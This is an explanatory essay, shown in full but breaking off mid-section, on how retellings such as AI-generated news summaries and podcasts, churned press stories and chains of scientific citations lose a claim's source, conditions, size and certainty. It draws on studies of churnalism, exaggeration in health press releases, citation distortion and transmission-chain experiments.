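# AI-generated summaries and podcasts, and the loss of sources in public discussion of AI capabilities and risks

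## What secondary media is, and what ties a claim to its source

Secondary media is any text, audio or video that reports what another source found or said, without new reporting or research. Examples include a newsletter item about a scientific paper, a podcast episode in which the hosts discuss a company's announcement, and a newspaper story based almost entirely on a press release, a practice critics call churnalism. The label describes how one work relates to another, so a newspaper article can be secondary for the test results it repeats and original for the interview its reporter did. A retelling can also become the source of the next retelling.

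Until a few years ago, people produced almost all secondary media. Language models now produce a good deal of it, often with no editor between the model and the audience. Wang (2024), in *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources*, announced Google's Audio Overview, which turns the documents a user uploads to NotebookLM into a conversation between two synthetic hosts. Valentine, in *How AI news clustering works at PulseAugur*, describes an AI news site that Valentine founded. Every fifteen minutes, software polls more than 200 sources and groups the items about the same event. A language model then writes a summary of each new group, which is online two to four minutes after the poll. Valentine built the site because AI news is so repetitive. By Valentine's count, a single announcement can turn up in sixteen places, including the company's own blog, a research paper,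 several Reddit threads and a couple of newsletters, and most of the sixteen are retellings.

### Provenance, attribution and the four elements of a claim

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what it passed through on the way to the reader. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a World Wide Web Consortium note, defines provenance for data in general as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge whether to trust it. Attribution is the visible part of provenance, the words that tell a reader who made the claim, such as "according to the auditor general." A claim can have a full provenance record in a database or at the foot of a web page and still have no attribution in the sentence people read.

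To weigh a claim, a reader needs four elements of it:

- its source, meaning who found or said it, and what interest they had in the result
- the conditions under which they found it, such as the method, the date, and the people or the software version they tested
- its size: how large the effect was, or how often the failure occurred
- its certainty, meaning how sure its authors were

Research on science news has classified some of the ways these go wrong. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) sorts the changes into four dimensions. A report can turn a correlation into a cause, drop a hedge such as "possibly associated with", use sensational language, or make a finding more general than the study allows. In the paper's example of the last change, a report applies a result about older people with type 2 diabetes to everyone with diabetes. Such overgeneralisation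 is what usually happens when the conditions are left out. The scheme has no category for a missing source, which is easy to overlook because the sentence reads well without the source.

### A complaint about NotebookLM

PulseAugur's *Google's NotebookLM Audio Overview tool produces inaccurate AI summaries* shows how someone's complaint became a news item, but it has no authority on the quality of NotebookLM. Its three sentences state that the tool "has been found to produce inaccurate summaries", that its conversations sound convincing but misrepresent the original, and that this raises concerns about AI summaries in general. According to a disclosure below the text, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, one of Google's smaller models, wrote the summary from one source. That source is a post on the social network Mastodon, which says that Audio Overview "generates bogus output" and distorts the original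 content. The post links to a September 2024 blog post on Conferences That Work, the website of Adrian Segar, who designs conferences. PulseAugur's only listed source is therefore itself secondary, and the item is at least the second retelling.

The source of the claim appears on the page but not in the summary. Readers have to scroll down to learn that one person complained on Mastodon. In the summary, the tool "has been found" wanting, a phrase that suggests a test or an inquiry and doesn't identify who did the finding. The source is also missing from PulseAugur's running list of stories, which shows only a category label, a headline and the first lines of each summary. PulseAugur does identify the source in its story on a very similar complaint, *User reports Gemini frequently incorrect, fabricating details*, which opens with the words "A user on Mastodon" and has a note classing the material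 as user opinion.

The reader also never learns which documents the blogger uploaded, how many there were, or what the hosts got wrong. The Mastodon author left out these conditions, so the model is not to blame. In its editorial standards, PulseAugur promises that the model receives the full text of the sources in a group and that the site cites nothing it has not ingested. The blog post is not on the list of sources, so presumably the model never had it and could not have restored the conditions.

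Another complaint about the same tool does include the details a reader needs to check it. In Dorf on Law's *NotebookLM's Podcast Feature Is Not Ready for Prime Time* (2024), a legal blogger reports feeding NotebookLM eight recent columns and says it missed that the Supreme Court had already overruled *Roe v. Wade*. The blogger also describes a second test on the same columns in chat mode. This is still one person's experience, but anyone could repeat the tests.

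The date of a claim is also one of its conditions, and an important one for software. At launch, the Audio Overview hosts spoke only English and listeners could not interrupt them. The product now has a new name, supports more than 80 languages and lets listeners join the conversation, according to Google's current help page, *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*. PulseAugur's summary has no date, and its phrase "has been found" sounds like news, although Google released the model that wrote the summary in mid-2025, more than half a year after the blog post.

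The claim never included an error rate, so a retelling could not lose it. "Generates bogus output" and "produces inaccurate summaries" could each describe a tool that errs every time or one that errs one time in fifty. Other people's accounts differ on this point. In the launch announcement for Google, Wang warned that the hosts "sometimes introduce inaccuracies", while Benjamin, in *Google's Audio Overview can create podcasts. We put it to the test*, judged the results "reasonably accurate" after trying a variety of texts and links.

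The model itself introduced the change in certainty. It replaced "bogus" with the milder "inaccurate", but it also made one user's annoyance read as an established fact. A check for sensational wording would have rated the summary as better than the post.

To its credit, PulseAugur names both the model and the single source, which many publishers would not do. Its labels are less helpful. Its editorial standards list Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 as the models that write the summaries, but this item names a different model. The Mastodon post is labeled TIER_1, which Valentine says reflects a source's authority and helps stop a viral Reddit thread from outranking an announcement that major outlets have covered. Valentine also writes that the site publishes its source lists in machine-readable form, which lets ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity cite its pages when they answer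 questions about AI. An assistant that repeated "has been found" from this page would add another retelling, and would cite PulseAugur instead of the person on Mastodon.

### False, unsupported and unattributed statements

The word "misinformation", a natural label for the NotebookLM item, covers three faults. A statement can be false, it can be true but unsupported by its source, or it can be fully supported by a source that the retelling no longer names. A reader can check the first against the facts and the second against the source text, but has to find the source to check the third.

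Research on automatic summaries illustrates the difference between false and unsupported claims. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark every passage that the article did not support. Four systems and a BBC journalist had each summarized every article. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which was false because Khan had not yet held the office. Another system and the BBC journalist both mentioned the "2016" election, which was correct, but the year appears nowhere in the article.

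The "2016" summaries lack what is usually called faithfulness. A faithful retelling contains only what its source supports, whether or not the source is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for summarising models, illustrates the difference with a passage that says water has a smell. A summary calling water odourless would be true but unfaithful. By the same logic, a summary that repeated the false claim would be faithful, and the error would come from the source.

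Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that make a summary better and are factually right, just as a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. But over 90% of the material that the systems they tested brought in from outside the article was wrong. Those were the systems of 2020, and models have improved enormously since then, so the figure is out of date. Even accurate additions are a problem, though, because the reader cannot tell which parts come from the source. Straight Arrow News' *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift* includes a journalist's reaction to an AI podcast of her own story, which had acquired material on flood mitigation and a tangent about disaster insurance being a scam. She could spot the additions only because she had written the story, and they made her doubt the rest and feel she had to go back through the primary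 sources.

Naming a source does not guarantee faithfulness either. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), a paper on how to measure summaries, correctly names that same 2020 study as the source of two findings but changes both. It says Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in "over 30%" of generated summaries, when their figure was more than 70%. It also says they showed that ROUGE, a standard score based on word overlap, does not correlate with faithfulness, when they concluded only that it correlates less well than some other measures. It is unknown whether a person or a language model drafted the passage.

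The third fault, the missing name, is clearest in two sentences by gemini-2.5-flash-lite. In PulseAugur's *Ontario auditor finds AI doctor transcriber hallucinates, makes errors*, the model again wrote that a tool "has been found" to make errors, this time a system that takes notes for doctors, but it also named a report by the province's auditor general. Without that name, the statement would be just as true and well supported, but readers couldn't distinguish it from the one about NotebookLM, where a person on Mastodon had found the errors.

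A test for support alone would miss this. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a widely applicable test. The system must supply a passage P along with its statement s, and an ordinary hearer must be willing to affirm "According to P, s". They call this attribution, which in the terms used here combines naming the source with faithfulness to it. The hearer may do some reasoning. For example, if a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, the hearer can affirm that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out. The statement "George Harrison was 25 years old" cannot be tested, because it doesn't specify when.

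PulseAugur's item mostly passes the test. The page supplies the post, and according to the post the tool does produce inaccurate output. Only "has been found" sounds wrong after "according to", since the post mentions no finding. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. That is sensible for grading a summariser, but it means an auditor's report and a casual complaint count equally as support. Readers need the source's name to tell them apart. The claim about NotebookLM is very likely true, since Google itself conceded inaccuracies at launch, and its main fault is the missing attribution.

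### Why AI is a demanding subject

Claims about what an AI system can do, or what harm it might cause, are hard for a reader to check. The details are usually in long technical documents, above all system cards, the reports AI companies publish with their models to describe the tests they ran and the results. Often the same company built the model, chose the tests and decided what to publish. It can benefit both from good safety scores, which reassure customers, and from alarming capabilities, which advertise a powerful product. Readers therefore need to know whether a result comes from the developer or from someone outside, but most will see only a retelling.

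Test results also mean little without the test conditions. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a language model, lists the format, metric, origin and number of items for each test. Two of the tests concern unfaithful summaries. In both, the model sees an article and a summary and answers yes or no to whether the article supports the summary. One has 400 items with summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the other has 1,250 items drawn from the work of Maynez and colleagues. A headline reporting that the model "detects AI hallucinations" with some percentage of accuracy would need to add that a coin toss gets half of such questions right, and that the 1,250 items come from research on the summarisers of 2020, which made cruder mistakes than current models. The two scores are not interchangeable, because the BBC summaries in the second test reword their articles much more freely, so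 matching words is less help in judging them.

Even a simple ranking can depend on the measure. PulseAugur's *AI models evaluated on meeting summaries, GPT-5.1 shows gains* covers a comparison of OpenAI models on city council meetings, White House briefings and private data. Below the headline, GPT-4.1-mini has the highest accuracy, GPT-5.1 leads on completeness and coverage, and the later GPT-5.4 beats GPT-4.1 on every measure. The claim "GPT-5.1 is better at summarising meetings" would be right only for readers who care more about omissions than errors, and it would have gone out of date within a few model releases.

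Leaving out the conditions of a test can make a risk seem larger or smaller than it is. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it could do, or write a fictional scenario designed to bring out a particular behaviour. A retelling that omits this presents what the model did in a test as what it does in ordinary use. The opposite mistake, understating a risk, gets less attention. "The model could not do it" may mean that the testers tried for an afternoon, without the tools or persistence of a determined attacker.

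## Press releases and news: how much is copied, and where exaggeration enters

Newspapers were printing other people's text under their own reporters' names long before language models wrote summaries. The best-known count of this practice is *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, by Lewis, Williams and colleagues at Cardiff University. It covers 2,207 domestic news stories, a quarter of them news-in-brief items, that the Guardian, the Independent, the Times, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail printed in two weeks of 2006, plus 402 television and radio items. The researchers chose the top end of British journalism because they expected the least copying there.

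The researchers searched for ready-made material behind every story. It could be publicity (PR) such as a press release, an earlier story in another outlet, or a report from a news agency, a company that sells finished stories to newspapers. In Britain that is mostly the Press Association, or PA. When they found such material, they compared it with the printed story and graded how much of the story came from it. These are their results for newspapers, as percentages of all stories:

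| How much of the story came from ready-made material | Agencies and other media | PR | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 30 | 10 | 38 |
| Most of it | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| A mix with other information | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| A little, with mainly other information | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| None that they could find | 25 | 46 | 12 |
| Other codes | 5 (available, not used) | 13 (suspected, not found) | 8 (unclear) |

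Ready-made material made up all or most of 60% of newspaper stories and 34% of broadcast items. The Times ran a Ministry of Defence press release about a soldier's George Cross almost verbatim, and the Mail's story on a hay fever vaccine reproduced a release from the drug company Cytos without adding anything. Health stories relied on PR the most, with 37% coming wholly or mainly from it. Businesses issued 38% of the PR material that reached the newspapers, and charities and campaign groups issued 11%.

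The newspapers almost never acknowledged the copying. Nearly half of the stories were wholly or mainly text repeated from agencies or other media, but only 1% credited an agency and 72% carried a journalist's name. For example, the Telegraph ran a front-page story about broken sewer pipes at Wembley stadium under a reporter's name. Most of its key facts and quotations had gone out on the PA wire the day before, and the rest had appeared in the Sun and the Evening Standard.

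These figures cover only whether a story credits the source of its wording. A story with copied text can still tell readers who made the claim. PA warned in one story that indebted people in their thirties were turning their parents' homes into "ant hills" by moving back in. It had rewritten the story from two press releases by Friends Provident, a pensions company promoting the idea of a shared family pension. Only one fact, an estimate of 3.5 million returning children, came from elsewhere. But PA named Friends Provident and the trend forecasters it had hired, so readers could see who had an interest in the claim, though not that a press officer had written most of the story.

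Publicity often reached the papers through news agencies. Of the 259 stories that seemed to consist entirely of PR, 47% closely matched agency copy. Errors spread the same way. In April 2006 a parliamentary committee issued a press release about overpaid tax credits, a state benefit, and put total payments for 2004–05 at £15.8 billion. PA mistakenly reported this as the previous year's total, and the Express made the same mistake the next day. PA's story also gave two different counts of the families affected. The Mail printed "nearly two million" and the Express "hundreds of thousands", either of which could have come from PA's story.

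Lewis and colleagues blamed workload for the copying, and thought it would be "grossly unfair" to blame reporters. Company accounts showed that national newspaper groups employed about as many editorial staff in 2004 as in 1985, with averages of 741 and 786. Meanwhile the average paper grew from 14.6 editorial pages to 41 by 2006. Each journalist had to fill about three times as much space, and PA's own reporters described writing up to ten stories a day. The staffing figures are patchy, since some include online staff or sister titles. More seriously, the team analysed only stories from 2006, so they could show that workload had grown and that copying was common, but not that copying had increased.

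### What matching text cannot show

Studies that compare news stories with press releases cannot show whether a reporter checked the copied text before printing it. Van Hout and Van Leuven's *Investigating ‘Churnalism’ in Real-Time News* lists this as a limit of all text-comparison studies. The Daily Mail defended itself on the same ground. In Press Gazette's *‘Churnalism’ study claims news mainly PR and wire copy*, its spokesman said that the paper takes agency copy like everyone else but devotes "time and talent" to "checking and expanding those reports".

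The Cardiff researchers looked for visible signs of checking. They found that 87% of stories had a single main source. In half of the newspaper stories of this kind, the reporter set no other information or opinion beside that source, and the reporter did so thoroughly in only 19%. Of 112 stories that depended on a specific factual claim, 70% offered no corroboration. These figures make the Mail's defence hard to accept as a general answer, but the true rate of checking must be somewhat higher than they show, because a phone call that only confirms a fact leaves no trace in the story.

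Matching can also miss influence. The publicist Mark Borkowski told the researchers that he had promoted a television presenter's comeback by placing interviews in a few chosen outlets, without sending out press releases, so there was no source text to find. Matching can also wrongly indicate copying when a newspaper and an agency have both quoted the same speech. Lewis and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because most journalists read the agency report first.

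A later automated count was much lower. *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale* (Nicholls, 2019) used software to find runs of seven identical words shared between about 160,000 articles, published by leading American and British news sites in one month of 2017, and the output of four news agencies and some 24,600 press releases. By this measure, 70.1% of the articles' text was original, 27.3% came from agencies and 0.05% came from the press releases.

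Part of the gap comes from how the studies measured copying, as one of the Cardiff examples shows. In March 2006 a regional agency, Mercury, wrote that British guidelines "encourage the general public to eat more oily fish" and that "higher amounts are advised after a heart attack". The Mail kept the content but changed "the general public" to "us", split the sentence in two and moved the heart attack to the start of the second one. The two versions share at most five words in a row, so Nicholls's test would count the passage as original, while a human coder would see at once where it came from. Lewis and colleagues also counted stories, whereas Nicholls counted text, so a long original article weighs more in his figures than a short copied one. Nicholls trusts the agency result but not the one for press releases, because he had releases from only one distributor and PR firms increasingly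 write to journalists directly.

The two studies also differ on how often news outlets credit agency text. Nicholls found that sites using a lot of agency text generally credited it, and that three quarters of uncredited articles contained at most 1% agency text. The findings may differ because crediting practices were different for print reporters in 2006 and websites in 2017. Some sites, such as Mail Online, publish whole agency feeds under the agency's name.

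Belgian figures are also lower. Van Hout and Van Leuven describe a study of 4,515 foreign news articles in four Belgian papers between 1995 and 2010, in which 25% used agency copy, 20.5% recycled other outlets' articles and 11.1% used PR. The study counted only sources that the articles mentioned, so it missed any unacknowledged use. In a second Belgian study, 105 articles clearly resembled press releases from the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, but 76 of them contained additional reporting, and the papers used fewer of the charity's releases in 2010 than in 1995. This is a small sample from one charity, but it is evidence against the idea that copying only increases everywhere.

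News now also includes text written by language models, often without disclosure. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes an audit with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which flagged about 9% of newly published articles. Other researchers had found that Pangram wrongly flags fewer than one human text in a thousand, so false alarms cannot explain a figure of that size. Press releases have changed too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) describes a search for machine-assisted wording in up to 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. A detector can show that a model probably wrote a sentence but, like text matching, cannot show whether an editor checked it. Some AI-made podcasts now copy newspaper stories too.

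### How the 80 per cent figure changed

The Cardiff study's most famous result, 80%, is the sum of the first four rows in the last column of its table. Lewis and colleagues gave 60% in their own summary. Their chapter on news content does mention 80%, but as an estimate by the PR expert Julia Hobsbawm, who thought that 60%, and more commonly 80%, of the content of any serious outlet had some PR in it.

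Press Gazette reported that some 80% of stories in the quality papers were "at least partly made up of" recycled agency or PR copy, which matches the total of the four rows. It left out some of the conditions, including that the study covered domestic news in two particular weeks. It also wrote that "fewer" journalists were now producing three times as many pages, but the researchers had called the number of journalists "fairly static".

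Further down the article, Press Gazette listed the share of stories made up mainly of PR or agency copy at each paper: 69% at the Times, 68% at the Telegraph, 66% at the Mail, 65% at the Independent and 52% at the Guardian. These figures look inconsistent with the overall 60%, since only the Guardian falls below it. They differ because the researchers dropped the 8% of unclear cases before comparing papers, which raises the overall share to about 65% (60 out of 92). Readers could not have worked this out from the article.

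A popular online encyclopedia's entry on churnalism uses harsher wording, stating that 80% of the stories "were not original" and that reporters generated only 12%. The 80% includes stories that consisted mainly of the reporter's own information, with a little agency copy mixed in. The two figures don't add up to 100% because the entry leaves out the unclear cases.

*FM radio news* (2009), an Australian study of a radio newsroom, gives another version of the finding, that "up to 80 per cent of Fleet Street news is based on" agency copy, other media or press releases. "Up to" presents a total as a maximum, and "based on" is too strong for a story with one borrowed quotation. The original figure came from five papers, but "Fleet Street" is the old name for the whole national press. The study credits the finding to Nick Davies, the Guardian journalist whose book *Flat Earth News* made it famous.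 The next figure in the abstract is the study's own result, that nearly 90% of networked bulletins originated with agencies, other outlets or media releases, so readers may compare two numbers that measure different things.

Van Hout and Van Leuven, in a chapter that is careful about method, give a third number, writing that "no less than 70 percent" of all articles in British print journalism rely to some degree on prepackaged information. That figure is the total for agencies and other media alone, without PR. They took it from a 2008 article in which three of the Cardiff researchers reported the same data, and they quoted its passage on agencies correctly just below their own mistaken summary. Nicholls quoted the researchers' sentences directly, with the page number, and so reported their findings unchanged.

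People made all these changes without a language model, and most are small. They affect the claim's size and conditions far more than its truth, because copying was common by any of the measures. The retellings also leave out the Cardiff team's ties to Davies and the Guardian. According to Press Gazette, the team did the research for Davies's book, which attacks the press for copying. Davies wrote for the Guardian, which came out best, and the team had collected some of its data in the Guardian's newsroom. Nothing suggests that this tilted the coding, but a reader judging the ranking of the papers would want to know it.

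### Where exaggeration enters health news

The harm in copying a press release word for word depends on what the release contains. The oily fish story that the Mail took from Mercury came originally from a *British Medical Journal* press release about a review of 89 studies. The Mail's rewrite kept the researchers' statement that they could not tell what effect the fats had on death rates, but dropped the condition that each study had compared a treatment group with a control group.

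To find out where exaggeration starts, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared all 462 press releases on health-related studies that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers they announced and the 668 national press stories that resulted. They looked for three kinds of overstatement that went beyond the paper: more direct advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or computer simulations.

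The researchers rated causal claims on a seven-step scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its main claim was higher on the scale than the paper's.

Much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases. Of those where the question arose, 40% gave stronger advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% went further in applying non-human research to people. The news followed them closely:

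| Kind of exaggeration | Exaggerated news when the release exaggerated | Exaggerated news when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% |
| Non-human research applied to people | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues express the last row as an odds ratio of 56, which is easy to misreport. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. At 86% the odds are about six to one, and at 10% they are about one to nine, so the odds differ by a factor of more than fifty while the share of exaggerated stories is about nine times as high. The ratio is also imprecise because this part of the analysis included only 115 news stories, and it could plausibly lie between 15 and 211.

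The right-hand column shows how often journalists exaggerated when the press release had not. Multiplying these rates by the number of stories in each group gives a rough split between exaggeration that began in press releases and exaggeration that journalists introduced. About three quarters of the news stories with exaggerated advice followed a press release that had already exaggerated, as did about seven in ten of those that overstated causes and six in seven of those that stretched animal or laboratory results.

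The study has two weaknesses. First, it is correlational, so press officers and journalists might have independently exaggerated papers that were easy to overstate, though it is well established that science reporters work from press releases. Second, it measured exaggeration against the journal paper without checking whether the paper was right. If scientists overstate their results in journals, which they often do, the true rate of exaggeration is higher than the study's figures. If a paper was too cautious, a bolder press release may have been justified, although few press releases gave any justification. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who approve press releases before universities send them out.

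### Do caveats cost coverage?

The 2011 data gave little support for the fear that newspapers won't want a cautious story, which is an obvious reason for press officers to leave out doubts. Newspapers picked up 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of the others. For causal claims the figures were 57% and 50%, and for non-human research 50% and 43%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Newspapers picked up 69% of the releases that included a caveat about cause and 51% of those that did not, but few releases had such caveats, and press officers may have added them only when they already knew newspapers would want the story.

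*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on health press releases. Nine British press offices, at universities, journals and research funders, sent the researchers 312 drafts before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. In the first, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" or "is linked to" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. In the second, they suggested a plain statement of what the study could show, for example that it was observational and could not establish that wine caused cancer. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got only a change of synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject the suggestions. The team then coded 2,257 resulting news stories without knowing which group each came from.

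The effect was small when the groups were compared as randomly assigned. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording for the release, and in 52% when they had not. Almost all of this difference came from the group that received both suggestions, where the figure was 62%. Drafts that got only the wording advice did no better than the control group. The figures were 62% and 60% for the main claims in the text, and 15% and 10% for statements about cause. Either of these differences could be due to chance.

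The differences are much larger when press releases are compared by their final content. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32% when it did not. About 20% of stories told readers whether the study could show cause and effect if the release had done so, and under 1% if it had not. But this comparison is not randomised. Press offices that chose careful wording may also have had careful reporters on their lists, or less dramatic studies to announce. Adams and colleagues say that this result is correlational.

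The experiment was weak because its control group had already improved. Without advice, 70% of press release headlines and 82% of main claims suited the evidence, so the advice could add little. In the two years before the trial, fewer than 10% of these offices' releases on observational studies had carried a caveat about causation, but by the time of the trial more than 30% of the drafts did. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a decline in overstated causal claims after the 2014 study. That fits the idea that the criticism embarrassed press offices into changing, but many other things happened in those years that could also explain the decline.

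The trial is more useful on coverage. The same share of releases, 55%, got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested better-matched wording. With suggested caveats the share was 53%, against 56% without, a difference too small to tell from chance. A small loss of coverage remains possible, but a large one is very unlikely. When releases were compared by their final content, 66% of those with a statement about cause got into the news, against 52% of those without.

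In the same trial, four out of five news stories left out an explicit caveat even when the press release contained one. A cautious verb in the main claim survived much more often, perhaps because a reporter can cut a separate sentence about study design without changing the rest of the story, while "may" is part of the claim. Writers of original documents who want their uncertainty to reach people reading later accounts would probably do better to express it within the claim.

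### How scientists lose the source themselves

Scientists can also distort each other's findings when they cite them, even though they have to name the source in a fixed format. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, tested this with one claim from neurology, Greenberg's own field. The claim was that the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a wasting disease, contain abnormal amounts of beta amyloid, the protein associated with Alzheimer's. Many specialists treated this as established.

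Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them. Of the ten most important papers with measurements, four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the rest, though a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones. Nobody had refuted the other six, but authors rarely cited them, and the laboratory behind the supportive papers never cited a study of its own that went against the claim.

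Papers without any data did much to spread the belief. Greenberg traced citation paths, the chains in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third. Of the 220,553 supportive paths, 63% ran through one review article, and 95% ran through four reviews by a single research group. These percentages are more informative than the total, because paths multiply with each new link and a few hundred citations can produce a great many.

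Some claims changed as papers cited them. The laboratory had written that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited this for the statement that the deposits precede other damage, although there had been no new experiment in between. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Of 37 citations for the idea that the protein builds up early, nine were to papers that did not discuss timing. Greenberg obtained grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health under freedom of information law and found the same citation practices in them, sometimes in the argument for funding.

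One claim about one rare disease can't show how common this is. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to a more familiar claim, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of its freshwater use. The study covered 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support of the claim provided any data, and 60% to 80% of citation paths ended at a document that had no data or did not contain the number. Recalculating the shares from the available data gave 18% to 50% for crop production and 45% to 90% for water use. In about 9% of the paths, a hedged figure such as "30–40%" became exact, and in about 8%, a firm figure became vaguer. Retelling can therefore make a claim sound more or less certain, and controlled experiments on chains of retellings can measure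 which way it shifts.

A citation is the strictest form of attribution, but here it falsely reassured readers. A reader who sees a name and a year assumes that the cited paper contains the evidence. Checking requires reading that paper, and often another one that it cites.

### How far AI news depends on company sources

If news repeats what press releases claim, it matters who issues the releases about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Companies supplied more of the sources than any other group, and the coverage often amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do.

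The Reuters Institute describes this result slightly differently in different places. The factsheet's page says a majority of articles are "pegged to industry concerns". *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the institute's news item about the factsheet, says nearly 60% of articles were "focused on" new industry products, announcements and initiatives. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later Reuters Institute article, says nearly 60% were "indexed to" them, and that 33% of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. "Indexed to" is a weaker claim than "focused on", because an article can be prompted by an announcement and spend most of its length attacking it. None of the three phrases means that the articles copied press releases, so this 60% should not be compared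 with Cardiff's 60%.

The figures are also from 2018, before ChatGPT, when AI was a smaller subject. Later evidence is mixed. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* studied coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and found it more nuanced and critical than earlier accounts of media hype had suggested. But those are three leading papers with large staffs, and most readers get their AI news elsewhere. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), a content analysis of Denmark's business press, recommends that editors include more types of sources, investigate AI's promises in practice, and give more room to barriers and to companies that don't use AI. Its search terms, codebook and full dataset are public, so others can check the criticism.

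Recent evidence on how much English-language news relies on press releases is mostly expert opinion. In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says that journalists tend to take AI developers' claims at face value. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, says in the same article that outlets rarely check later whether a product worked as its maker described. Text matching cannot detect this omission because there is no follow-up story to compare.

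News coverage of AI is also concentrated on a few companies. Carma, which sells media measurement, examined 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 leading outlets across 37 markets. In its report, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), OpenAI accounted for 22% of all coverage of individual AI companies and Anthropic for 4%. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of all AI coverage, and the Chinese system DeepSeek in 19%. Carma has a product to promote, and these numbers measure how often outlets mention a company, not whose account they accept. They do suggest that an uncorrected overstatement would spread furthest if it came from OpenAI, because its announcements start with several times the audience of almost anyone else's.

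## Chain experiments: what is lost when a text is retold several times

An AI company's announcement can reach a reader through a news agency, a newspaper, an AI summary and a podcast. If each reteller works from the previous version instead of the original, the series is a transmission chain. A qualifier such as "in a laboratory test" that survives each retelling with probability r survives n retellings with probability rⁿ. After five retellings, that probability is 0.59 if r is 0.9, and 0.33 if r is 0.8. If every reteller works from the original, each version keeps the qualifier with probability r.

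A claim is less likely to survive retelling intact than any one of its qualifiers. If its source, conditions, size and certainty each have a 90% chance of surviving a retelling, independently of one another, there is a 66% chance that all four survive one retelling and a 12% chance that they survive five. Real values of r can be far lower than 0.9. In the British trial of health press releases, about four in five news stories dropped an explicit caveat, so r was about 0.2. At that rate, about one version in 25 would still include the caveat after a second retelling.

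The formula assumes that r is the same at every step and that a qualifier that has survived earlier steps is no more likely to survive the next. In practice some qualifiers are more likely to survive than others. A cautious verb, for example, survives more often than a separate sentence about study design. Suppose half of the qualifiers always survive and the other half have a 60% chance of surviving each retelling. The average r starts at 0.8, but after five retellings 54% of the qualifiers remain instead of 33%, because the less durable ones are mostly lost early. The formula overestimates how many remain if each version has to be shorter than the last, since r then falls along the chain. A lost qualifier can also return if a reteller checks the original or knows the subject.

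### People shortening medical papers

Real chains are hard to measure because researchers seldom know which version of a story a writer worked from. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) built their own in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. They took the abstracts of 16 widely discussed *New England Journal of Medicine* papers on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. One paid online worker cut an abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, another cut that version to 500, and so on down to 64, about the length of a headline. Other workers cut the original abstract straight to each length. Both methods lost information for lack of space, so any extra loss in the chains came from retelling a retelling.

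The researchers broke each abstract into short statements of fact, and workers judged whether each summary kept a fact whole, kept its gist, left it out or contradicted it. Retelling reduced accuracy most for the paper's conclusion. According to the study's introduction, the chains conveyed the conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length, though the results section gives the gap only as "greater than 15%".

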